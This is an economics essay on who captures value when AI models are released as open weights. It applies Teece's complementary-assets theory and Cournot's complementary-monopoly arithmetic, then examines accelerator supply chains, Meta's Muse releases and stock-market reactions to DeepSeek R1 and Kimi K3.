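The actuators in a humanoid robot and the software that controls them are cospecialized. Engineers size a knee actuator for the robot's weight and speed, and the control software learns how that actuator responds, including its friction and delays. Moving the software to a robot with different joints usually means more training, and the actuator's maker has few other buyers for that knee actuator. This applies to the assembled unit, since the bearings and many of the motor parts inside have plenty of other uses. The software and actuators would depend on each other less if one program could control many kinds of body, or if robot makers agreed on standard joints. Robot makers haven't settled on a dominant design yet, so suppliers have a reason to hold back from building factories for any one version.

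**Magnets** are generic. The strong rare-earth magnets in a robot's motors are also used in electric cars, wind turbines and loudspeakers. Manufacturers cut and coat each magnet to fit its motor, but this is a small adaptation, like the mould for a shoe sole. Magnets could also be called specialized, because robots depend on them but they don't depend on robots. Accelerators exist because of AI, whereas magnets would sell in large numbers even if nobody built robots. That makes a magnet maker more dangerous to a robot company, because it could stop supplying the company and lose little business.

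An ordinary warehouse is generic, since any trader can use a shed with shelves and loading docks. Makers of humanoid robots promote them partly as able to work in buildings designed for people. A warehouse whose floors and racks fit only one kind of robot is cospecialized with that robot and its software. A network of warehouses and delivery routes close to customers is specialized, because many sellers depend on it but it doesn't depend on any one of them. Teece quotes a participant in the personal computer industry of the 1980s, when manufacturers were struggling to get into the shops: "The point of distribution is where the profit and the power are".

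These labels don't determine who profits, because an asset can be both generic and scarce. Winter (2006), in *The Logic of Appropriability*, asks instead whether the innovator can buy the complement in competitive markets without raising its price much. If so, it doesn't matter how much of the complement the innovation needs. If supply is limited, a successful innovation pushes up the complement's price and its owners gain, even if they never adapted it for anyone. Accelerators have been scarce in this sense during the AI boom, unlike ordinary warehouse sheds.

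### Six complementary assets, some of them not physical

Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj applied Teece's theory to generative AI in 2024. They identified six complementary assets:

- the computing environment for training
- the capacity to serve models to users
- safety and governance procedures
- benchmarks and metrics
- large amounts of non-public training data
- data network effects, by which a model improves as people use it and their feedback goes into further training

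They forecast that a few large firms would control the main models because those firms controlled these assets. Newcomers would mostly build applications on top, as developers do for Apple's and Google's phones. According to MIT Sloan's *Openness, control, and competition in the generative AI marketplace*, Azoulay added that the firms controlling the models would decide which applications to allow and what share of the revenue each developer could claim.

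They doubted that openness alone would prevent this. Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominate the market for synthetic insulin because of their brands and distribution, though the patents on its formulation expired more than two decades ago. AI had a similar test in March 2023, when the weights of Meta's Llama leaked. Within a month, outside developers had produced many new versions, and by the end of the year 30% of the language models introduced by start-ups and academic groups descended from Llama. But customers kept adopting the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

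Their forecast has been more accurate about revenue than about new entrants. Closed models took more than 95% of the revenue in the OpenRouter data for 2025. But DeepSeek and Moonshot, neither of them a technology giant, have since released models close to the best American ones, so start-ups could do more than build applications, at least in China.

Only the first two assets are largely physical, and even they include software and integration with browsers and messaging apps, so making chips plentiful would not remove every advantage of the large firms. Someone who wants to run a published model mainly needs machines, because the weights already contain what the model learned from the developer's data and feedback. Training a better model also requires fresh data, and a company selling a model to hospitals or banks needs customers to trust its safety procedures. Azoulay and colleagues warn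 that strict safety rules could widen that gap between large and small firms, and they point to research finding that concentration among web service providers rose after Europe's GDPR privacy law.

Who holds power after an open release therefore depends on more than who owns the hardware. The mix of assets that matters also varies by field. In structural biology, the data for predicting protein shapes were mostly public, and academics could obtain enough computing power. A university team produced RoseTTAFold soon after Google DeepMind's AlphaFold.

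Azoulay and colleagues thought the best hope for an open field might be one "rogue" giant that released its models to weaken the others. They had Meta in mind. Such a company might benefit from outsiders' improvements, sell services that work better with a standard model, improve its reputation, and attract researchers who prefer to work in the open. They compared the possible result to Android, which brought smartphones to many more people and kept some pressure on iPhone prices. But they noted that Google had at times tightened its control of Android, and Meta could change its terms too. Open weights also would not give newcomers the other assets they needed to build competing models.

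Since then, the supply of open models has come to depend less on Meta and more on Chinese developers. Alibaba, with its cloud business, resembles the giant that Azoulay and colleagues imagined, but DeepSeek and Moonshot do not. Having several publishers makes the supply less vulnerable to one company's decision to stop releasing models, though it may still be vulnerable to a policy change in Beijing.

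### Objections to the theory

Teece's original account was about a single product with a fairly clear use, but AI has thousands of uses. In 2018 Teece revised the account, arguing that inventors of such broad technologies typically keep only a tiny fraction of the value. The British company Pilkington introduced the float process for making flat glass in 1959, and by 1974 the process had cut production costs by about 75%. Pilkington had strong patents but could not build glassworks all over the world, so it licensed the process for 6% of revenues, and most of the benefit went to other manufacturers and consumers.

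Gambardella, Heaton and colleagues (2021) explain in *Profiting from enabling technologies?* that an inventor would need complementary assets in every industry that used such a technology to profit from it in each one. Echelon, a Californian start-up, launched a networking system in 1990 that could connect automated equipment in buildings, factories and homes. Tens of millions of devices use its standards, but Echelon lacked the assets to profit in each industry, and another company bought it for $45 million in 2018.

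The revision strengthens the case that open developers will earn little, but makes it harder to predict who will earn more. Most complementary assets matter in only a few industries. For example, owning a warehouse network gives a company no power over legal research or drug discovery. Accelerators are the main exception, because nearly every use of a large model needs them.

Teece also concedes that bottlenecks are hard to identify and can move. For example, in 2016 Ceccagnoli and Rothaermel could list chip foundries in their table as generic assets that any designer might hire, but making the most advanced accelerators now depends heavily on TSMC.

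Jacobides, Knudsen and Augier (2006), in *Benefiting from innovation*, challenge the advice to own the scarce asset. They argue that the term "cospecialized" conflates how much two assets gain from each other with how easily a firm can switch suppliers. A firm can do very well without owning any of the suppliers if its product becomes more valuable alongside a complement that many of them compete to provide.

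Carmakers have kept control of their industry even though many of their suppliers own specialized factories. Jacobides, MacDuffie and Tae (2015) attribute this to carmakers managing the customer's experience, guaranteeing quality and acting as integrators at the top of a hierarchy of suppliers. An AI company could try the same approach by making its models run well on several makers' chips. Chipmakers that support open models are using the same idea in reverse, since they gain when many developers compete to supply the software.

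Owning a factory doesn't guarantee an advantage over software companies either. *Who profits from industry 4.0?* examines robots, sensors and AI in car making, where factory owners compete for the gains with "digital entrants" that sell automation advice and data analysis. The owners are likely to keep more of the value if they use their closer knowledge of where the data come from to develop automation methods. Free software should help them, but only if they have people who can use it.

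Teece's theory has less to offer on control because he was mainly interested in profit, though his examples do include control. Companies that license petrochemical processes often keep the catalyst secret and supply it themselves, so a plant that breaks its licence can lose its supply and may have to close. A closed model gives its developer a similar hold over customers, and open weights remove it. Teece also says that locking up a specialized asset so that an innovator can't use it usually takes a government's help. His examples are governments that close their markets to foreign firms and make them license their inventions to local companies. He treats these as ways of moving profit from one country to another, but a government might equally restrict a part such as a magnet to put pressure on a rival, and accept lower profits as a result.

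Teece also largely leaves out users' gains. He compares the profits of innovators, imitators and asset owners, and treats customers mainly as a source of revenue. Profit is only part of the value an invention creates, so asset owners could take all the profit and still leave users much better off.

Winter gives a simple condition for when an invention gets made. Let *V* be its total benefit, *S* the share its inventor keeps and *C* the cost of making it. The inventor will go ahead if *S* × *V* is greater than *C*, and everyone else receives (1 − *S*) × *V*. The computing behind Llama 3.1-405B cost an estimated $170 million, so a developer that kept 1% of the value would cover that cost if the model were worth $17 billion to the world. The other 99% would go to users, hosts, chipmakers and others. A small share for the inventor therefore need not stop progress, although Winter doubts that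 innovation needing large investments would flourish if inventors kept so little.

The condition doesn't determine how users and the owners of the machines split the 99%. That split depends largely on how much the owners can raise their prices once the model is free.

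## Where the money goes when one of two necessary parts becomes free

A simple market shows how users and the owners of the machines divide the gains from a free model. Suppose a job takes one robot and one copy of its control software, and neither is any use alone. If the pair costs P, users buy Q = 100 − P pairs, so each cut of 1 in the price brings in one more buyer. Robots and software cost nothing to make, so all income is profit. *Users' surplus* is the most each buyer would have paid minus what they do pay, added up over all buyers. Here it equals Q × Q ÷ 2.

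The method dates to Cournot's *Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth* (1838), in which he imagined one monopolist selling copper and another selling zinc to buyers who wanted only brass.

### Two monopolists, then one

If the software seller charges s and the robot maker charges r, users buy 100 − s − r pairs, and the software seller earns s × (100 − s − r). These earnings are zero when s is 0 and when s is 100 − r, because the pair then costs 100 and nobody buys. They peak halfway between, at s = (100 − r) ÷ 2. By the same reasoning, the robot maker's best price is r = (100 − s) ÷ 2. Both conditions hold only when each seller charges 33.3. The pair then costs 66.7, users buy 33.3 pairs, each seller earns 1,111, and users' surplus is 556.

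Now the developer publishes the software, so s is 0. The robot maker's best price is 50, at which it sells 50 robots and earns 2,500. Its gain of 1,389 is more than the 1,111 the developer gave up. The sceptics' fourth premise therefore holds, and the robot maker now has all the profit. But users' surplus also more than doubles, to 1,250.

The robot maker and its users can both gain because the two monopolists had been hurting each other. If the software seller had cut its price by 1, the robot maker would have sold one more robot for 33.3, but the software seller would have received none of that money, so it had no reason to cut. A single company that owned both parts would also charge 50 for the pair, so users would have done just as well if the robot maker had bought the developer and kept charging for the software.

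Cournot concluded that a merger of such monopolists helps consumers, unlike a merger of competitors. *Doubling Back on Double Marginalization* (Linnemer, 2022) recounts that the American engineer Charles Ellet reached the same result in 1839, calculating that dividing a transport line between two companies would raise the toll by a third. The price of 66.7 is likewise a third above 50. If one seller sets its price before the other, Linnemer's formulas give a combined price of 75, and a free release then helps users even more.

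### Three makers, many makers, or thirty robots

Suppose instead that three companies make identical robots, the software is free, and each company decides how many to build. If the other two build X between them, a company that builds q sells each robot at 100 − X − q, so it earns the most by building (100 − X) ÷ 2. When all three do this, each builds 25. Users buy 75 robots at 25 each, the makers earn 1,875 between them, and users' surplus is 2,813. With n makers the price is 100 ÷ (n + 1), so it keeps falling as more companies enter. With so many makers that none can influence the price, it falls to the cost of production, which is zero here, and users get the entire surplus of 5,000.

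The outcome is very different if only 30 robots exist, nobody can build more for now, and the robots' many owners accept the going price. Thirty users will pay 70 or more for the job, so a robot and the software together cost 70. While the software is for sale, its seller can charge the whole 70 and earn 2,100, because a robot owner would rather accept almost nothing than leave a machine idle. Once the software is free, the same users bid for the same 30 robots, the robots' price rises to 70, and the 2,100 goes to their owners. Users' surplus stays at 450.

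The arrows in the table show the change from paid to free software. The "before" figures assume that each side takes the other's price as given, except in the case with 30 robots, where the software seller sets its price first.

| Who supplies the robots | Price of the pair | Software seller's income | Robot suppliers' income | Users' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One maker | 66.7 → 50 | 1,111 → 0 | 1,111 → 2,500 | 556 → 1,250 |
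| Three competing makers | 57.1 → 25 | 1,837 → 0 | 612 → 1,875 | 918 → 2,813 |
| Many makers, unlimited output | 50 → 0 | 2,500 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 1,250 → 5,000 |
| Many owners of 30 robots | 70 → 70 | 2,100 → 0 | 0 → 2,100 | 450 → 450 |

So hardware owners capture what the developer gives up when one company has a monopoly or the stock of hardware is fixed. Three competitors capture about two-thirds of it, and owners capture none of it when anyone can make robots. But none of the 30 robots' owners could stop the trade, just as none of the island's taxi owners could.

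The effect also depends on the size of the fixed stock. With 60 robots, the software seller would make the most by charging 50, which leaves ten robots idle and the rest renting for almost nothing. After the release, the total price users pay falls to 40, all 60 robots are used, their owners earn 2,400 and users' surplus rises from 1,250 to 1,800. Free software helps the users of scarce machines only if its old price was keeping machines idle. It is doubtful that AI meets this condition in the short run. Garicano and Saa-Requejo, in *Three theses on AI value capture*, report that rental prices were rising in 2026 even for older accelerators, which would be unlikely if many of them were unused.

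Cournot also found that when the supply of a part is fixed, its owners bear all of any tax on it. A government could therefore tax away some of the 2,100 that passes to robot owners without raising the price to users, though the tax would also weaken the incentive to build more robots.

### Several bottlenecks in a row

An AI service needs more than one physical part. Garicano and Saa-Requejo describe the AI laboratories as squeezed between customers who can switch instantly and suppliers "who are each monopolists in their layer". Cournot's method also applies when there are several such suppliers. Suppose the model, the chip's design, its manufacture and its memory each have a single supplier. Each charges 20, so the service costs 80, and users' surplus is 200. If the model becomes free, the remaining three suppliers charge 25 each, so the total falls only to 75. Users gain 113, while the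 three suppliers gain 675 between them.

The price is thus 25 when three companies make the same robot, and 75 when each controls a different necessary part. Counting the firms in an industry is therefore of little use without knowing whether they compete with one another. The chain of four monopolies overstates the problem in AI, since three companies make most of the advanced memory, but it shows why opening one layer might help users little.

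The example also assumes that owners charge all they can. Garicano and Saa-Requejo find that Nvidia and TSMC instead ration their output at prices well below what buyers would pay, apparently to build a larger future market. If the owners of the 30 robots sold them at 40, each buyer would keep the remaining 30. Until suppliers raise their prices, some of the scarcity income goes to customers with long-term contracts, who are mostly big companies.

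### What could overturn the arithmetic

The result changes if users have an alternative, and the change depends on which part the alternative replaces. Suppose an older machine, sold for 20, can do the same job as the monopolist's robot with the same software. The monopolist can then charge no more than 20 for its robot. While the software is for sale, its developer charges 40, so the pair costs 60. When the software becomes free, the total price falls to 20 and users' surplus rises from 800 to 3,200. A small model that runs on a laptop has the same role as the older machine, at least for tasks it can manage.

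Suppose users have an alternative to the software and robot together, such as a human worker who would do the job for 40. The two sellers can then charge only 40 in total, and the robot maker charges the same price once the software is free. Users' surplus is 1,800 either way because the worker's price already capped what they paid. The release only moves income from the developer to the robot maker.

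Some users need the scarce part less than others. A company that already owns enough computers keeps all of its saving when a model becomes free. Robots may also have other uses. Cournot set up the equations for parts with several uses but found them too complicated to yield general conclusions. When supply is fixed, though, it is fairly clear that extra demand from users of the free software raises the price of robots for everybody, including people who run different software and gain nothing from the release. In AI, customers of closed models could pay more because users of open models are bidding for the same accelerators.

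The example also assumes that the software seller starts with a monopoly. Actual developers compete, so an open release may remove less profit than it does in the example. Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue that open models already cap what the laboratories can charge, and compare $1.15 per million output tokens for the Chinese model MiniMax M2.5 with $25 for Claude Opus 4.6. But the gap could equally mean that many customers don't regard the two as interchangeable. The newsletter Interconnects expects people who depend on coding agents to keep paying a large premium for the best closed models. In the example, if every user valued the paid software at 20 more than the free one, and robots were plentiful, the developer could still charge 20 and earn 1,600, down from 2,500.

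The same Interconnects essay predicts that several companies will share the work of serving open models, and that alternatives at each layer will push its price towards cost. This matches the table's row with many makers, and it depends on new suppliers entering. Each robot added to the stock of 30 lowers the price by 1, and at 100 robots the owners earn nothing. How fast supply could grow differs greatly between server racks and chip factories.

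### Why the owner of a scarce part pays for free software

The robot monopolist gains 1,389 if the software becomes free, so it would pay up to that amount to make that happen. It could buy the developer's rights for a little over 1,111 and publish the code, or hire programmers to write a free rival. The programmer Joel Spolsky set out this logic in *Strategy Letter V* (Joel on Software, 2002). He observed that demand for a product rises when its complements get cheaper, and advised companies to turn their complements into commodities, goods that many sellers offer in interchangeable form. *Laws of Tech*, a later collection of cases, notes that Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian had discussed the idea at length in a 1999 book.

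Spolsky used this idea to explain why large companies were spending money on free software. Sun and Hewlett-Packard, which sold computers, paid programmers to improve Gnome, a free desktop for the Linux operating system. Transmeta, which made processors, employed Linus Torvalds, who created Linux. A software company can use the same strategy on hardware. Microsoft kept the right to license its operating system to every manufacturer of personal computers, and the computers became cheap and interchangeable while the operating system did not. Spolsky's simplest illustration is a small town where the best restaurant has a two-for-one offer on Valentine's Day and the babysitters double their rates. They can do so because the number of babysitters is limited, like the number of robots in the example with 30 robots.

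Who pays for free software depends on how concentrated the market for the hardware is. When three robot makers share the market, free software is worth 1,263 to them together but only 421 to each. They would gain as a group from a project that costs 1,000, but each would rather the others paid for it. If robots are a commodity, their makers gain nothing from free software and have no reason to contribute. So concentration in hardware is one of the reasons free software exists.

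Nvidia fits the pattern well. It signed the July letter and has published its own models, including the Nemotron language models and GR00T, which controls humanoid robots. Anyone who builds on these models will probably need accelerators, most of which Nvidia sells. Nvidia gains more if the free software runs best on its chips, which may be why some of the code it contributed to llama.cpp runs only on them.

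But the incentive has limits. A chipmaker that has already sold all it can make, and does not intend to raise its prices, gains little today from one more free model, so it must be investing in later demand. OpenAI and Anthropic also account for a large part of the demand for computing, so free models that cut deeply into their income would hurt two of the chip industry's best customers. The robot example leaves out this link because the software seller there buys no robots. And if Chinese developers supply good free models anyway, an American chipmaker can benefit without paying for more.

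Spolsky thought hardware companies would find the strategy difficult. A small piece of code can make different machines interchangeable, but people rarely treat two programs as interchangeable because even trivial differences annoy them. His cautionary example is Sun, which was making both of its sources of profit, software and hardware, easier to replace by promoting free software and Java, a language whose programs run on any maker's computer.

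### When a developer gains by opening its own model

A developer with no scarce hardware to sell needs a different reason to publish its AI. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents an economic model in which a developer sells access to its AI, a business adapts that AI for its own customers, and a rival developer arrives in the second period. Openness in the paper means everything that makes adaptation easier, from documentation to downloadable weights. The developer can still charge for running its AI, as Alibaba does for Qwen.

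Openness brings in more use at once, but some of what the business learns from the published material also makes it easier to adapt the rival's model later. Use has an opposite effect too, because the business gains experience that applies only to the model it already has. It stays if that experience is worth at least as much as the help the published material gives the rival. The developer's best strategy therefore depends on how much such experience counts:

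- If it counts for little, the developer opens fully, charges a high fee and lets the customer leave. Xu and colleagues call this *Harvest*.
- If it counts for more, the developer keeps the high fee and withholds material to make leaving harder (*Defend*).
- If it counts for a lot, the developer cuts its fee and opens up further, though not completely, because heavy use now ties the customer in (*Dominate*).

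As experience becomes more important, openness first falls and then rises, so a very open developer may have either given up on keeping its customers or made them dependent on it.

Gold's proposal to require open weights for every public model could reduce welfare. A developer that has been charging a business a low fee to keep it as a customer may find that it can't keep the customer once full openness is compulsory. It then raises the fee while it can, and the business invests less in adaptation. Xu and colleagues find that this problem can disappear if the business can take its experience to another model. Their result also depends on the developer controlling the fee for running its model. Once anybody can download the weights, other hosts can undercut a higher fee, so the objection is weaker against Gold's law than against a disclosure rule.

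They report a similar effect for subsidies. Under some conditions, a small payment towards the cost of using AI leads the developer to raise its fee by more than the subsidy, so the customer pays more.

Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, estimated the incentives for companies to make their models open. They scored 95 open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and OpenAI on six aspects of openness, and measured adoption by the number of developers who built on each model on Hugging Face between July 2023 and October 2025. They found that the immediate benefits of being open covered less than half the immediate cost. They attribute the rest to future benefits, since outside developers produce data, recipes and bug reports that improve the owner's next model. A hundred more developers was associated with a gain of about 0.05 in the next model's quality,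 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Only Qwen showed a clear short-run payoff. This fits Teece's theory, because Alibaba sells cloud services and DeepSeek does not.

The estimate of the long-run benefit is less secure than it looks because nobody can observe what openness costs a company. Jamison and Yu inferred the cost by assuming that companies had chosen sensibly, so their estimate of long-run value may include the effect of motives missing from their equations, such as prestige or government encouragement. Their evidence on adoption is more direct. Greater openness attracted developers to weak models, but the effect shrank as quality rose and turned negative at about 0.43 on their quality scale, within the range of the models they studied. They suggest that the best models are too large for most people to run themselves, which makes the right to run them less attractive. If so, the need for hardware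 reduces the value of openness to the company as well as to the user.

### Meta closes its best model, then opens an older one

Meta was for years the most prominent American company to publish its models. In 2024 it explained that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model". It makes its money from advertising, so it could give models away to weaken its rivals, as Azoulay and colleagues had hoped. According to Fortune (2026), the Llama models, which Meta began to release in February 2023, gave it influence over the field while competitors took more of the revenue.

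That changed on 8 April 2026, when Meta launched Muse Spark, the first product of an expensive new research group, and kept it closed. Meta's shares rose 6%, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026). Zuckerberg said the same day that the Muse family would later include open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026), which also noted the lukewarm reception of the last Llama models. Meta then sold access to Muse Spark 1.1 at a lower price than most of its peers charged. *Meta Sparks A Price War* notes that advertising revenue can subsidise such prices, and quotes Zuckerberg's complaint that other laboratories had "very high margins". Selling a closed model at a low price also puts pressure on those margins, and it keeps the customers with Meta.

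Meta returned to open weights in stages. On 10 August it published Muse Glimmer, a model small enough for a personal computer, under a permissive licence, as Chan (2026) reported in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*. When it released Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September, it would not say whether the weights would follow, according to Constantin (2026) in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. On 15 October it published Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion weights, 42 billion of them active at a time, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as the earlier version 1.2. Meta had released a stronger model, Muse Wonder, three days before publishing these weights.

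Meta therefore publishes a small model and an older large one, and holds back its best. This makes commercial sense. Jamison and Yu found that openness declined as models approached the frontier, where a developer can earn more by selling access. But Meta reopened its models during a public argument over open weights in which it had taken a side, so politics may explain the timing as well as economics does. Futurum Group's *Meta Reopens Its Models* points out that Meta loses usage data through open release, because a downloaded copy sends back no record of how people use it, whereas Meta collects prompts and answers for training from some customers of its paid service. This also weakens the argument that open releases pay for themselves by improving the next model, though Meta could still learn from what outside developers publish.

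Companies that own the complements helped distribute or promote Meta's open model. Chen (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, reports that customers could get the weights through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which rent out the machines to run them. Meta promoted Apple's desktop computers in its announcement. According to AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* (2026), Apple said that four of these computers together could run the model at more than 36 tokens a second.

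## Chips and data centres

Four Apple desktop computers can together run Muse Spark Open because it is a fairly small model by the standards of late 2026. Its weights take up about 408 gigabytes when stored at four bits each, and the computers use only a small part of them for each token. Kimi K3 is more than three times as large, and few people could ever own the hardware it needs. The sceptics' third premise, that few parties own the physical parts, is therefore strongest for the biggest open models.

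### What a free file needs

K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.4 terabytes at four bits each. An accelerator works at full speed only on weights in the fast memory attached to it, and Nvidia's largest recent accelerators have 288 gigabytes, so running K3 at full speed takes at least five. At eight bits per weight, which keeps more of the model's accuracy, it takes at least ten. DeepSeek's R1, released eighteen months before K3, had 671 billion weights and would fit on two at four bits.

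Five accelerators would provide a very poor service, though. As a model writes, the machine stores intermediate results for every earlier token in the conversation, so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new token. Each user's conversation needs its own share of this working memory, and the share grows as the conversation gets longer. Five accelerators would have 40 gigabytes left over for all users, while K3 can take in a million tokens at once. Manufacturers usually build servers with eight accelerators, which would leave about 900 gigabytes.

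Idle time is a bigger obstacle for a small user than memory. A server can read the weights from memory once and use them for many people's requests simultaneously. Suppose a server with eight accelerators rents for $40 an hour and gives each user 33 tokens a second, about the speed at which Taboga reports K3 running. One person using it alone would get about 119,000 tokens an hour, at a cost of $337 per million. If 50 people shared it at the same speed, the cost would fall to about $7 per million. Moonshot charged $15 per million, so on these assumptions a host needs at least 23 simultaneous users to match its price. A host with steady traffic can therefore undercut a small one, even though both have the same weights.

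Moonshot itself ran short of machines and paused new subscriptions within days of launching K3 on 16 July 2026. It had the model, the engineers who built it and customers ready to pay, but could not serve them all. Taboga takes this as direct evidence that a published model is only one part of a service. But this is a single episode, and a popular launch can overwhelm a company in any industry. The shortage didn't seem to worry investors much, since Moonshot was reportedly seeking a Hong Kong listing at a valuation of about $30 billion, on annual recurring revenue of roughly $300 million.

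### From lithography machines to clouds

Making an accelerator starts with lithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns onto silicon discs called wafers, layer by layer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. Nordqvist (2026), in *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*, reports that ASML expects its planned output to fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028. It had already discussed a 30% expansion for 2028 and is now considering a larger one. The expected shortfall depends on customers' forecasts, which they can still revise.

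TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, uses these machines to make chips that other companies design. Its chairman, C. C. Wei, says almost every AI company works with it (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*). High-performance computing, the category that includes AI accelerators, brought in 68% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, against 21% for smartphones. Wei said supply was still far short of demand, and he could not tell whether the gap would shrink because customers kept raising their orders while TSMC expanded. The company has nearly 20 factories under construction and plans to invest $60 to $64 billion this year.

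Tesla and SpaceX started their own chipmaking project, TeraFab. TSMC is discussing a partnership with them but insists on operating any factory itself. Even for companies with plenty of money, TSMC's experience in running a fab is evidently harder to buy than the building.

An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips placed right beside the processor and connected to it at a very large number of points. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. Advanced packaging then joins the memory stacks and the processor on a single base. TSMC does much of this work too, and some of the 13 factories it plans to build in Taiwan over the next few years will be for packaging. Because a processor is useless without its memory, a shortage at any of these steps limits the number of accelerators. Having three memory suppliers helps buyers when the suppliers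 have spare capacity. If all three have sold out, the price behaves more like that of the 30 robots in the earlier example.

Nvidia designs most of the accelerators but owns no fab, so it secures capacity by promising to buy it. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of a company filing, puts Nvidia's supply commitments at $390 billion, up from $279 billion. That is more than three times its revenue in the latest quarter. These commitments leave less capacity for other chip designers, but they could also cause Nvidia large losses if demand fell.

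The table compares the three companies' accounts for the quarter that ended in September 2026, or on 25 October for Nvidia. Nvidia's figures are from Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Gross margin is the share of sales left after production costs.

| Company | Position in the chain | Revenue | Gross margin | Net income as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
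| ASML | Only seller of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | €11.7 billion | 57.5% | 42% |
| TSMC | Makes the chips for almost every AI company | $46.7 billion | 66.4% | 51% |
| Nvidia | Designs most accelerators | $115.8 billion | 74.8% | 56% |

Even the lowest of these margins is very high for a company that makes physical products. The margins also compound along the supply chain. Out of every $100 a customer pays Nvidia, about $25 covers production, and part of that $25 is TSMC's margin. If TSMC received the full $25, which it does not, its production costs would be only about $8.50.

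Chip suppliers' profit margins limit how far free software can lower prices. The accelerator is the largest cost of hosting an open model, and competition between hosts can remove the hosts' profit but not Nvidia's or TSMC's.

The companies' margins don't match how hard each would be to replace. ASML, the hardest supplier in the chain to replace, has no competitor in its most important product, yet its margin is the lowest of the three and its net income is less than a tenth of Nvidia's. Part of the reason is that ASML also sells older kinds of machine, for which it has rivals.

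Margins can also shrink. TSMC reports a gross margin of 67.7% in the second quarter and expects about 66% in the fourth, partly because its factories outside Taiwan cost more to run. Nvidia forecasts 71 to 72% for its next quarter, according to secwatch.observer. These are small changes from a very high level.

Most users reach this supply chain through a cloud company. Three companies control roughly two-thirds of the world's cloud computing, according to Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026), a commentary adapted from a speech to the European Parliament. That figure includes storage and ordinary business software, so it isn't a share of accelerators. The commentary warns that such companies can use preferential access, bundling and long contracts to decide which start-ups grow. It says this conduct is hard to observe, and it gives no example of a cloud company doing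 it to an AI developer.

Nvidia's sales give a rough idea of who is buying accelerators. The largest cloud and internet companies, which it calls hyperscale customers, accounted for $60.1 billion of its $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue. Everyone else, including smaller AI clouds and ordinary businesses, bought $47.5 billion, up 195% in a year, while data-centre revenue as a whole grew 110%. These growth rates imply that the hyperscale share fell from about 69% to 56%. Ownership of new accelerators is therefore spreading, at least among wealthy companies. Access may not be spreading too, because a smaller cloud may rent most of its machines to one large AI laboratory.

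Cloud companies have made money from other people's free software before. Taboga recalls that the spread of open-source software from the 1990s did not wipe out the industry's profits, though established vendors had feared it would. Amazon built a business on hosting open database software that it did not own, and Microsoft, once hostile to Linux, later offered it on its own cloud. Free web-server software helped make the commercial internet possible, which increased demand for paid databases and computing. But companies whose main product became free could still lose heavily. Taboga also notes that the comparison is loose because companies now publish open weights for strategic reasons, after expensive training runs.

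Nvidia is moving into distributing open models. secwatch.observer lists an agreement for Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face, which had earlier turned down Nvidia's money. If the purchase goes through, the company that sells most accelerators will own the main site for sharing open models and employ the people who maintain llama.cpp. Anyone could still copy the models and llama.cpp, but Nvidia would have much more influence over how well they run on other companies' chips.

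### How investors reacted to two open releases

If open models move income to the owners of hardware, share prices might show it, because investors try to estimate future profits. Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, compared the market's reactions to DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, but prices moved mainly a week later, after adoption figures and outside analyses circulated, so his first window runs from 24 to 27 January. Prices reacted to K3 almost immediately, so his second window runs from 15 to 17 July 2026. The table gives the change in closing price from the first day of each window to the last, starting with the largest falls after K3.

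| | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | no price | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | no price | −17.1% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| SOX (chip companies) | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| OpenAI (futures) | no price | −5.0% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Anthropic (futures) | no price | −1.8% |
| S&P 500 (large US companies) | −1.5% | −1.5% |
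| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Xiaomi | +0.7% | +3.9% |

Zhipu and MiniMax are Chinese AI laboratories that publish open models. The Anthropic and OpenAI entries are prices of futures on cryptocurrency exchanges, where people bet on what the companies would be worth once listed. These futures are thinly traded and hard to compare with ordinary shares.

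American indices fell by almost the same amount both times, but different companies lost the most. Taboga thinks this is because the two releases brought different news. DeepSeek reported computing costs of about $5.6 million for R1's base model and $294,000 for a later training stage, excluding earlier research. The Stanford AI Index had estimated $79 million for GPT-4. Many investors concluded that the world would need fewer accelerators than they had assumed, and sold Nvidia shares. Later analyses cast doubt on DeepSeek's figures.

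Moonshot made no such claim for K3. Its price per token was roughly half what OpenAI charged for GPT-5.6 Sol, but well above the prices of several slightly weaker models. On this reading, investors learned in July 2026 that one more company could sell a nearly leading model, which was bad news mainly for others selling such models. Until then, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had been the highest-scoring open model on a widely used performance index, and MiniMax had the only open model that took in images and video directly.

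Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also publish good open models, yet the share prices of Alibaba and Tencent hardly fell, and Xiaomi's rose. These companies own cloud services, devices or large customer bases, so they can earn money from AI no matter who makes the best model. Taboga therefore argues, in line with Teece's theory, that open models redistribute *rents*, meaning income above what a supplier needs to stay in business, towards the owners of complements, and that a company's exposure depends on what it owns besides the model.

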